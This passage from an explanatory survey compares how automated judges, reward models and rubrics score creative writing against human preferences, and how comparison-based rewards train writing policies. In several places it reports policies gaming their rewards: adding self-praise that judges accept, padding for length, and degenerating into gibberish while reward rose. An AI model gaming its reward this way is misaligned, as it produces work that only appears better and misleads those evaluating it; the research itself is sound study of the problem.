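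The 57% figure differs from the 78% Reddit figure in two ways. The stories were written by language models, and the figure measures agreement with individual choices rather than with the combined taste of a crowd. If readers typically split about 60 to 40 on these pairs, 57% is close to the best possible score, but if they mostly agreed, it is poor. In either case, the reward model was comparing the stories it rated best and worst out of 64, which should be easier than comparing two at random.

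### Pairs matched for correctness and length

An automated judge can often pick the better of two texts by spotting mistakes, without assessing style. To remove that shortcut, researchers at ByteDance and M-A-P, an open-source AI research community, built WritingPreferenceBench, described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, in categories including poetry, fantasy, eulogies and advertising copy.

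Twenty models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignored instructions. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores were at least one point apart and the lengths did not differ greatly. The match on length is loose, though, since the standard deviation of length in English was about three times as high for preferred responses as for rejected ones.

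| Type of judge | Number tested | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models, which output only a score | 4 | 46.8% to 62.6% | 51.2% to 55.6% |
| Prompted judges | 14 | 46.4% to 68.7% | 42.0% to 62.7% |
| Generative reward models, which write out reasoning first | 3 | 56.8%, 62.5%, 81.8% | 50.3%, 62.6%, 73.3% |

The scalar reward models averaged 52.7% over both languages and the prompted judges 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%, but individual judges varied widely. On 1,200 pairs, guessing will almost always score between 47% and 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 65.7%, and Doubao-1.5-Pro, at 68.7%, clearly picked up something that the annotators valued, while OpenAI's o3, at 48.1%, apparently did not.

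Disagreement among annotators cannot explain most of the judges' low scores. The filters removed many of the pairs that split annotators, and the median scores of winners and losers were 3 and 2 in English and 3 and 1 in Chinese. One reward model also predicted 81.8% of the English labels, so the labels must follow a pattern that a model can learn. Some close calls will still have passed the filters, because only two of three annotators had to agree, and three readers choosing at random will do that unless one of them calls a tie.

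*Beyond Correctness* attributes the 81.8% to written reasoning, but the other results make that doubtful. All three generative reward models come from the RM-R1 series and write out their reasoning. In English, two of them did no better than the best scalar model, and in Chinese, one did worse than all four scalar models. The strongest and weakest of the three both have 7 billion parameters but are 25 points apart in English, so the starting model or its training must matter a great deal. Among the prompted judges, reasoning ability had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). In LitBench, training a judge to reason made it worse.

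Accuracy also varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts, and one scalar model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But these samples are small, as the percentages fit totals of 25 English poetry pairs, 23 English script pairs and 11 Chinese poetry pairs. The 18.2% would then be 2 out of 11, and a judge guessing at random would score that low or lower about 3% of the time. With more than 300 combinations of model, genre and language, a few results like that are to be expected.

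The result for scripts is harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below half on them. The judges seem to have shared a preference that the annotators did not. But there were only 23 pairs, so I would not draw general conclusions about scriptwriting from them.

Two of the scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, so one row may be a copying error. This makes the 52.7% average slightly uncertain.

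### Marketing professionals and other experts

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare short pieces of marketing work by 16 models. Both pieces in a pair answered the same brief, which was for one of 100 brands and called for an insight about the customer or product, a campaign idea or a "wild idea". The models ranked very close together across the 11,012 comparisons, with the top model expected to beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time.

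Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then compared the same pairs under three prompts. Bhat and colleagues ranked the models by the judges' verdicts and compared each ranking with the professionals' ranking. The rank correlations ranged from 0.04 for Gemini on insights to 0.63 for Claude on wild ideas. Bhat and colleagues conclude that such judges should not replace expert review.

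That conclusion may well be right, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. With 16 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, and only 5 of the 27 do. The human ranking is also uncertain. Each model appeared in roughly 460 comparisons per type of brief, so its win rate is uncertain by about two percentage points, and most win rates fell between 45% and 55%. A second panel of professionals might not have closely reproduced the first panel's order. American participants, for example, favoured o3, while Australian and British ones tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat.

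*JudgeBreak* (2026) reports the most extreme figures. The benchmark has 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries and safety, and compares judges and reward models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. Probes on Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged 78.1%, against 70.1% for the best reward model or an unaided GPT-5.4 judge. On expert-annotated creative writing, the probes reached 96% and the reward models 11% to 15%.

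A score of 11% is much worse than guessing. Reversing those verdicts would make them right 89% of the time, so the reward models could tell the texts apart but consistently gave higher scores to the ones that experts rated lower. This could happen if the weaker texts shared a feature that reward models score highly, such as a smooth, conventional style. The probes had an advantage over an unaided judge because they learned from labelled examples. But where annotators disagreed about quality, every method, including the probes, scored only about 57%.

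### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | Readers | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit users | Stories by people, with a clear gap in upvotes | 58–73% for prompted judges, 78% for the best trained models |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Trained annotators | Texts by models, screened for errors, with a gap in scores | 42–69% for prompted judges, 50–82% for generative reward models |
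| Bhat and colleagues | Marketing professionals | Short ideas by models of similar ability | Rank correlations of 0.04–0.63 |
| *JudgeBreak* | Experts, in its hardest creative setting | Creative writing rated on 14 dimensions | 11–15% for reward models, 96% for probes |

Automated judges sometimes match human preferences as well on creative writing as on ordinary chat. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), ensembles of judges matched human preferences on 69% to 70% of English chat comparisons, about the same as the better judges in LitBench did on creative writing. How researchers build the pairs probably matters more than the type of writing. Pairs chosen by a gap in upvotes keep every difference that readers noticed, including muddled plots and awkward wording. WritingPreferenceBench removes the most obvious faults, so judges that relied on them have little left to help them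 choose between the texts.

The choice of readers can matter even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap.

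Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, found a similar effect with simulated readers. They had automated judges compare answers to coding problems from the point of view of four kinds of user. On the same problems, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model in 91% of comparisons for an advanced user but in no more than 8% for a beginner, an intermediate user or a researcher. No real users took part, so the study shows how much a judge's verdict depends on the reader it imitates, but not whether the imitation is accurate.

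LitBench, WritingPreferenceBench and Creativity Benchmark all tested judges from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges don't show a dramatic improvement, although they were tested on different tasks. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about the originality of research proposals 72% of the time, but on only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Kimi K3's best agreement with human labels in Cao and colleagues' tests was only slightly above 72%.

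*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an automated judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 subjective qualities. The rank correlation was above 0.30 only for elaboration, and it was 0.01 for surprise.

### Would another human do any better?

Defenders of automated judges can reply that the standard in these comparisons is too high. If two readers often disagree, no judge can match them both. If a judge follows the consensus as well as one more human reader would, it could replace that reader at a fraction of the cost.

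In some recent studies, automated judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges and five experts scored answers on three dimensions. The judges' kappa with the combined expert labels was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. That task is fairly objective, but *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found similar agreement for fiction. On 100 samples, people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. The judge did slightly worse than people on measures of quality and slightly better on measures of diversity, which are more subjective.

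However, as the short-story paper points out, comparing the judge's agreement with the majority to readers' agreement with each other can overstate how well the judge performs. Suppose each reader sides with the majority on 70% of pairs. Two readers then agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. A judge that behaves like one of these readers will match the majority on 70% of pairs, which looks better than the human figure of 58% even though the judge is no better than anyone on the panel. A fairer test leaves one reader out, then measures how often that reader and the judge each match the majority of the others.

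*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tests frontier models as judges of code summaries and descriptions of code changes. It groups items by how much the human raters agreed and compares the judges with a matched human baseline in each group. When raters disagree, the usual method of pooling their labels often makes judges appear to match or surpass people.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, has a similar mismatch because it compares individual human raters with an ensemble of judges. It reports agreement of about 0.45 between human raters and about 0.84 for the five-judge ensemble. But combining raters raises reliability. By the standard formula, five humans who individually agree at 0.45 would together reach about 0.80, which accounts for most of the gap. The ensemble was consistent but did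 not closely match people, since the judges' correlation with human ratings was about 0.40 at best.

Even a judge that matches one human reader cannot fully replace a panel. When a developer collects labels from many people, their individual quirks partly cancel out, but a single judge brings the same quirks to every label. For example, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly favoured compliance when people were split over whether a model should refuse. A panel of people with the same average accuracy would have preserved that disagreement in its labels.

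The argument that disagreement among human readers limits how well a judge can score is therefore strongest where readers really are divided, as in the *JudgeBreak* settings where nothing scores above 57%. It does little to explain the prompted judges' weaker results on WritingPreferenceBench, because another model predicted those labels far better.

### What post-training does to a judge's taste

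If automated judges have tastes of their own, one possible source is post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training tends to make a model's writing more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether post-training also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If it does, training other models on that judge's labels would push their writing to be more predictable too.

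The researchers followed two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of post-training. The model from each stage wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. To measure a story's predictability, the researchers used a language model to calculate how unexpected each successive word fragment was, on average.

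Stories became more predictable after post-training. As measured by a raw model from the other family, they were 7% to 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. But when judges were asked which story was better, no post-trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The data can't rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

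Other habits did grow. When asked which story was more creative, post-trained judges leaned further towards longer stories, and by the end of training both families' verdicts depended more on which story came first. The word "creative" also stopped working properly. As a basic check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies of themselves in which the words were in random order, and counted how often each judge chose the intact version:

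| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three post-trained stages | 47–48% | 97–98% |
| Zephyr, raw model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

When asked about creativity, most of the post-trained judges defaulted to the text in one position. The Zephyr judge, at 13%, instead confidently chose the scrambled words. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Asking for the "better" story fixed this, but judges still picked a story written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

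The models are small and older, and the main experiment has no human ratings. It also doesn't fully separate predictability from training stage, because the two stories in each pair came from different stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build cleaner pairs by making one model write less predictably, but some of the resulting stories contradicted themselves. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that gives unpredictable writing lower scores may sometimes be penalizing incoherence rather than unpredictability itself.

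## Scoring subjective work against written criteria

When a judge model is asked which story is "more creative", its choice depends on how it interprets the word, and some of the small judges that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested chose scrambled text. A rubric replaces that question with narrower ones, such as whether the plot makes sense. The answers add up to a score that developers can use for reinforcement learning on tasks that have no correct answer.

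Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method, which goes through six steps for each prompt:

1. A strong model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The average is only 7.5, so most rubrics are short.
2. The same model labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Pitfalls are likely mistakes, and a response earns the mark by avoiding them.
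3. The policy writes 16 responses.
4. A judge marks each response on every item, with 1 if it meets the item and 0 if it does not.
5. A weighted average turns the marks into a reward.
6. Training makes the policy more likely to write responses that beat the average of their group, and less likely to write the others.

The formula for step 5 is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

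where each c is the mark for one item and each w is its weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric. With a single item, such as "the final answer is 42", the formula gives the pass-or-fail reward that developers already use for mathematics.

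In a looser version, the judge reads the whole rubric, decides how much weight to give each item, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall. After training on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a small policy scored 35.9% on held-out questions, against 23.9% when the judge had rated responses without a rubric. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, which probably favours a policy trained with rubrics. But in a separate experiment, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions also rose slightly.

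Gunjal and colleagues found that the HealthBench score fell to 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer to work from. Rubrics for creative work may have a similar problem, because a reference answer there is only one possible attempt at the task, but the study tested only medicine and science.

### Two poems and five criteria

Suppose a user asks for a four-line poem about time, in memory of their father, and the policy writes two.

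Poem A:

> The clock ticks on, the seasons turn,  
> The candles of our childhood burn.  
> Though time may steal the days we knew,  
> My heart still keeps its love for you.

Poem B:

> Your watch still runs. I wind it every night  
> and set it by the kitchen clock you hated,  
> four minutes fast, so you'd be home on time.  
> This morning I was early, and I waited.

A plausible rubric, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights, might mark them like this:

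| Item | Weight | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly four lines | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is about the passing of time | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rhymes throughout | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says what the speaker feels | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids clichés | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 3.9. Poem A earns 3.0 of that, for a reward of 0.77, and poem B earns 2.9, for a reward of 0.74.

The rubric covers the length, the subject and the stock phrases in poem A. It leaves out most of what makes poem B effective, such as the clock the family kept fast for a man who was always late, and the last line, where the speaker waits for someone who isn't coming. Poem B also loses points for its partial rhyme, although the user never asked for rhyme.

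Rewording the fourth item, the least important in the rubric, can also reverse the ranking. If it instead reads "Conveys feeling through detail without stating it", poem A drops to 2.7 / 3.9 = 0.69 and poem B rises to 3.2 / 3.9 = 0.82. Even a small lead can have a large effect in training, because GRPO, a common algorithm, divides each response's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If these two poems were the whole group, scores of 0.77 and 0.74 would push the policy as hard as scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

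A longer rubric would help only up to a point. An item such as "The last line changes how the reader understands the rest" would credit poem B, but the rubric writer has to think of it before seeing any poems. A policy trained on it for long enough may also learn to end every poem with a twist.

### Drawing criteria from real responses

One way round the first problem is to show the rubric writer some responses. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of responses that already have a preference label. A model reads the prompt, both responses and the label, then writes criteria that explain why one response beat the other. Some criteria are hard rules, which restate the prompt's explicit requirements, and others are principles, which describe qualities such as originality or a consistent tone. If the label favoured poem B, the model might write "Includes a detail that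 could only belong to this father".

A model that knows which response won can always invent a reason for it, so Liu and colleagues add a filter. The same model judges the pair with the rubric but without the label, and they discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label. For prompts with several ranked responses, they keep the rubric only if the model's verdicts match the ranking on at least half of the possible pairs, and only the matching pairs stay in the training data.

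The filter is fairly weak for a single pair, because a useless rubric would pass about half the time by chance. It also removes pairs whose label the model cannot explain in a rubric. Some of those labels will be mistakes, but others may record a real preference for something like the ending of poem B. Many of the labels came from AI feedback or reward models, so reproducing them does not show that a rubric matches human preferences.

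Liu and colleagues then trained two models on the remaining data: one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that uses it to compare responses. They used both models to label data for DPO and tested the resulting policy on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with automated scoring. The policy's score for creative tasks rose 4.7 points, from 50.1 to 54.8. Planning, mathematics and information-seeking gained less, and only coding gained more, at 7.9 points. The relatively large gain for creative tasks suggests that rubrics don't help only with checkable work.

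*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a policy changes during training and may pick up habits that the rubric's writers did not foresee. One known example is self-praise, where the policy adds a sentence calling its own advice the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim.

Their method therefore updates the rubric during training. At each step, a model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and looks for differences that the existing items do not cover. It turns these into about eight new weighted items, which are added to the original rubric before the judge scores the responses. One new item rewarded responses that avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", faults that a checklist tends to encourage.

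The table gives results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests in which a judge compares each response with one from a reference model. The last column adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers.

| How the policy was trained | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
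| New items from comparison with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New items from comparison with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the whole gain disappeared after adjusting for response length. Much of what the policy learned was apparently to write more. Rubrics did not prevent this, but the problem is not specific to them, since the judge's ratings without a rubric had the same effect. Updating the rubric produced a real but small gain of two to three points.

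Rezaei and colleagues also explain mathematically why missing criteria matter. They assume that the true quality of a response is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some in the rubric and some not. The gap between the ideal training update and the actual one is then at most

√(average of ‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where ∇ log π is the direction that would make the policy more likely to repeat a given response. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The argument depends on quality being a sum, though, which is doubtful for poetry. The last line of poem B works only because the third line has explained the clock, so separate marks for "specific detail" and "strong ending" would not capture how each depends on the other.

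A judge could write new criteria for each pair of responses it compares. The criteria would fit the responses closely, but a judge that has read both may choose criteria that favour the one it already prefers.

### Thirteen criteria for fiction

The best evidence on creative writing comes from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Their rubric has 13 criteria, from following the prompt to originality. Several would be hard for any program to check, such as whether the story evokes "a genuine emotional response".

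One change to the usual method is that the judge compares stories instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt, the judge compares every pair on one criterion, and each story's reward is the share of the others it beats. A story that beats five of the other seven on plot gets 5/7, or 0.71, for plot.

Second, a new criterion is added every 100 training steps. The newest gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. When "show, don't tell" is added as the fifth criterion, it gets a weight of 0.5 and the first four get 0.125 each.

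Motwani and colleagues argue that a single overall verdict gives very little information about any one criterion. If a judge weights all 13 criteria equally, its verdict on two stories of similar quality carries about 1/169 (1/13 squared) as much information about originality as the answer to a direct question about it.

One of the two changes contributed more than the other. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's on FictionBench, one of three writing benchmarks in the study.

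| | All criteria from the start | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each story separately | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparison adds 12 to 18 points, while introducing the criteria gradually adds 4 points at best. Even that smaller gain is uncertain, because changing the order of the criteria can move the result by more than 4 points. Motwani and colleagues ordered them from basic to advanced, but three random orders did as well or better, at 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. On another benchmark, comparison did slightly better without the gradual schedule.

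The schedule seems to keep the writing varied. A standard measure of unpredictability in the policy's word choices stayed at 93% of its starting value over the whole run, but fell to 83% within 300 steps without the schedule.

Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time, with moderate agreement among themselves (kappa 0.55). This is much stronger evidence than another model's judgment. But the annotators compared the trained policy only with the original model, so this does not show that the new method beats ordinary rubric rewards.

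### Does a rubric reward only what it can check?

The main objection to rubrics is that they reduce a subjective task to what is easy to check. Rubrics for poems fill up with criteria like line count because these are easier to judge than whether the last line is good. Training then makes the problem worse, because a policy's score doesn't drop when it neglects a quality the rubric leaves out.

The way people write rubrics gives the objection some support. Rezaei and colleagues' annotators had to write objective criteria that a judge could mark in isolation, which rules out much of what readers value in a poem. *OpenRubrics* includes a case where the user asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges preferred the longer response for its vividness. The judge that used the rubric decided mainly on the paragraph limit, which was the easiest constraint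 to verify, although the rubric also had five principles about the quality of the writing. Its verdict was correct, since the longer response broke the limit and also contained stray text from what looks like a quiz. But the paragraph limit would not help a judge choose between two responses that both met it.

When Motwani and colleagues trained story-writing policies on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality rose for about 100 steps and then declined. A full rubric delayed the problem but did not solve it. With a fixed rubric and separate scores, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories showed no consistent improvement over the original model's. They became more repetitive, and a few contained strings of meaningless symbols.

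A written criterion can still be subjective. "Evokes a genuine emotional response" can't be checked the way a line count can, but human annotators judged that Motwani and colleagues' policy improved after training on questions like it. They preferred the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time overall, and 61.5% to 66.5% of the time on each of six separate qualities. The overall figure may be higher because readers responded to something outside the six qualities, or because several small advantages added up to a larger one.

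### Testing the criteria separately from the judge

A rubric can fail because it lacks the right criteria or because the judge applies them badly. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by changing only the criteria and keeping the same judge, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B. It uses RubricBench, a set of 1,147 response pairs whose surface features tend to mislead judges.

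| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge itself | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

The judge could apply good criteria but not write them. Sun and colleagues think this is because models list general qualities of good answers, such as clarity and completeness, that both responses being compared satisfy. People wrote criteria that distinguished between the two, such as whether a response includes a necessary safety warning.

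Bad criteria can be worse than none. On three more general benchmarks, the judge's average accuracy fell from 87.0% to 78.5% when it wrote its own rubric first, apparently because the rubric overrode a sound overall assessment.

Support Vector Rubrics builds a shared bank of criteria from about 36,600 labelled pairs. A model proposes criteria that distinguish each preferred response from the rejected one, and the method learns how important each criterion is and which prompts it suits. It then looks for pairs that the bank still gets wrong or only narrowly right. For each of these, a model writes a new response that is plausible but worse than the preferred one, and the method draws further criteria from the comparison. The name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier that likewise depends on the cases nearest the boundary. For a new prompt, the method picks six criteria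 before the judge sees either response, and combines the results as

margin = Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ

where αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ shows which response did better on it and how clearly. A positive margin favours the first response.

Much of the benefit comes from how the criteria are weighted. When Sun and colleagues weighted the six chosen criteria equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. This fits Cao and colleagues' evidence that the weights matter as well as which qualities a judge notices.

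These results weaken the objection because they show that even if self-written rubrics perform poorly, that does not prove written criteria are inadequate. Some of the missing criteria were checkable. In one case, a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction. One response gave only advice, while the other contained the revised text. The human rubric included a criterion for returning a revised text. The learned criteria had no equivalent and favoured the advice for its neat bullet points.

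But neither set of criteria was complete. The learned and human criteria led to different verdicts on 27% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. At least one was right on 96% of pairs, compared with 83% for either set alone.

RubricBench provides less evidence about poems. It covers chat, instruction-following, science, code and safety, but has no separate category for creative writing. It also scores every verdict against a single correct winner, so it cannot test criteria on pairs where readers legitimately differ. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with their method, so nobody knows how well the learned criteria would work once a policy learns to exploit them.

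### What human experts said about the marks

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results for rubrics in writing. For each writing prompt, a model produced one rubric specific to the request and another for general qualities such as fluency and creativity. Three automated judges used these rubrics to score responses to 50 creative and 50 report-writing prompts. Three human experts read each judge's score and reasons and said whether they agreed with both. They agreed in 89.3% of cases for creative writing and 91.3% for reports.

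If creative rubrics were much less reliable than factual ones, the two figures should be further apart. But the experts saw the judge's answer before giving their own opinion, and it is easier to accept a reasonable score than to arrive at the same one independently. They also reviewed scores for single responses rather than choosing between two, so an expert could accept 0.77 for poem A and 0.74 for poem B as fair and still prefer poem B. And they could agree with a score without considering what the rubric had left out.

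Rezaei and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which people marked responses against the rubric items and various judges tried to reproduce those marks. The judges averaged 0.81 on everyday prompts and 0.77 on expert ones, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale that Zhang and colleagues used to measure how well reward models detect divided pairs. These scores are good but far from perfect, even though annotators had written the items to be objective. Judges would probably do worse on items about emotion or style.

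*R2-Write* separates aesthetic judgements and cultural preferences, which it calls unverifiable, from faults that a judge can identify, such as repetition, factual errors and missed requests. Its method trains a policy to find and fix these faults while drafting. Yet on one writing benchmark, 70% of the useful revisions improved general quality, including clarity, coherence and depth, while 20% corrected facts or logic and 10% brought the text into line with the user's explicit requirements. A model classified the revisions, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that feedback from a rubric can improve more than compliance.

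### Which tasks suit a rubric

Rubrics work best when a good response must include specific things. Motwani and colleagues also trained a policy to answer health questions, using criteria such as whether the response mentions side effects. Scoring each answer separately improved the policy by 13.4%, nearly as much as comparing answers (14.6%). For fiction, scoring separately worked far worse than comparing. A judge can check whether an answer lists the side effects without seeing another answer, but "clear plot" is a matter of degree and is easier to judge with a second story for comparison. *R2-Write* reports a similar advantage for comparison in general writing. Its policy scored 78.4 when the judge compared each response with a reference text and 73.4 when the judge rated the response alone.

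The objection is therefore weak for advice, reports and explanations, and for creative requests with many explicit requirements. It is more serious for short pieces that depend on a single effect, such as jokes, metaphors and four-line poems. The stories in Motwani and colleagues' study were up to about 1,000 words long, with plot, characters and dialogue for the judge to compare. A metaphor has much less to divide into criteria, so success with stories may not carry over. A judge that applies the criteria well may still be biased, for example by underrating expert prose. And where readers want different things, the developer still has to choose whose standard the weights follow, as when reweighting a judge.

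## Training judges to compare creative responses

In Motwani and colleagues' study, a small model learned to write better stories when the judge compared them than when it scored each one alone. This is partly because GRPO measures each response against its group's average, so only differences within the group affect training. If a judge rates eight metaphors about time and gives one a 7, one a 9 and the other six an 8, those six score exactly the average and the policy learns nothing from them, even if a careful reader would have a clear favourite among them. *RankBuffer* (2026) shows this happening late in a training run, when separately scored responses often received similar scores.

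Putting the eight in order avoids ties. The reward can then depend on rank alone:

reward = −1 + 2q / (G − 1)

Here G is the size of the group and q is the number of responses in it that the judge ranked below the one being scored. With eight responses, the rewards run from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best in steps of about 0.29.

The steps between rewards are the same size whether the differences in quality are large or trivial. Eight nearly identical river metaphors get the same rewards as eight that range from dreadful to superb. If the judge slightly prefers longer answers, length will decide the order when the responses are otherwise equal, and the policy will be rewarded for length as strongly as for a large difference in quality. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparison instead reduces the padding that separate scores encourage. This is plausible, since a judge with a short and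 a long version side by side can notice that the extra length adds nothing. Finding out whether comparison increases or reduces padding requires training a policy and examining its responses.

### Comparing with a randomly chosen response

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese writing. Their judge is a generative reward model that reads two responses, writes principles suited to the request, critiques both responses and scores each from 0 to 10.

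To train the judge, Jia and colleagues started with about 30,000 labelled pairs of texts and used an ordinary reward model to select the clearest 10,000, in which the preferred response scored highly and well above the other. The judge's training data therefore included few close calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote example critiques for 1,000 of these pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. It favoured the first response about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only the 500 pairs on which its choice matched the label in both orders.

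After imitating those examples, the judge was trained with reinforcement learning, receiving +1 for agreeing with a label and −1 for contradicting it. A correct verdict received less if the two scores were close. For example, scoring the right response 7.5 and the wrong one 7.0 gave a reward of only 0.25. This pushed the judge to separate the two more clearly. A further adjustment gave correct verdicts less weight when the preferred response was in the position the judge was already favouring.

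The finished judge then supplied rewards for the policy:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, for example 16.
2. One of them, chosen at random, becomes the reference.
3. The judge compares the others with it.
4. A response gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it does not.
5. If 13 or more of the 16 rewards are the same, training skips the prompt, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

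Comparing responses with a single random reference gives, on average, the same reward as a full ranking. A response that the judge would place above 12 of the other 15 has a 12 in 15 chance of beating the reference. Its expected reward is therefore 2 × 12/15 − 1 = 0.6, the same as the ranking formula gives. (This leaves out the skipped prompts and the cases where the response is itself the reference.) The rewards are noisier than those from a full ranking, since any one response gets +1 or −1 and never 0.6, but the method needs only 15 comparisons for 16 responses, while comparing every pair would take 120.

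Jia and colleagues also considered using a strong response from an earlier round as the reference. They decided against it because the policy soon starts producing better ones, and then nearly every new response beats the reference.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained a second policy with GRPO and a scalar reward model, which scores each response alone. This policy exploited weaknesses in the reward model. Its responses were 45% longer than Writing-Zero's, and text justifying or praising the response made up about 22% of their length, against 4% for Writing-Zero. Some of its output degenerated into gibberish. It still got the study's highest score on WritingBench, a public benchmark with automated scoring, at 8.87 out of 10 against 8.29 for Writing-Zero. On an in-house test, Writing-Zero scored higher, at 3.84 against 2.83. A reward model also scored the in-house test, but the researchers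 found that its scores tracked human judgments closely.

The less accurate judge led to the better policy. It agreed with the labels 57.5% and 54.8% of the time on two sets of labelled writing pairs, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scalar model. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may be a poor guide here because a policy in training produces new kinds of response, including some that the test doesn't cover. However, Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so either could explain the improvement.

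Human readers confirmed that training had helped, but they did not clearly prefer the policy trained by comparison to the one trained on scalar scores. They compared responses to 166 prompts from policies that had started from an instruction-trained model rather than a raw one. The policy trained by comparison beat its starting model 47 times and lost 13 times, with 106 ties. Against the policy trained on scalar scores, it won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties, a split that could easily arise by chance.

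### Ranking a group without comparing every pair

A full ranking removes the noise of a single reference but takes more work. *RankBuffer* reduces this work by storing a short list of earlier responses for each prompt, initially four, in order of quality. The judge places each new response in one of the gaps between them, and only new responses placed in the same gap need to be ranked against each other.

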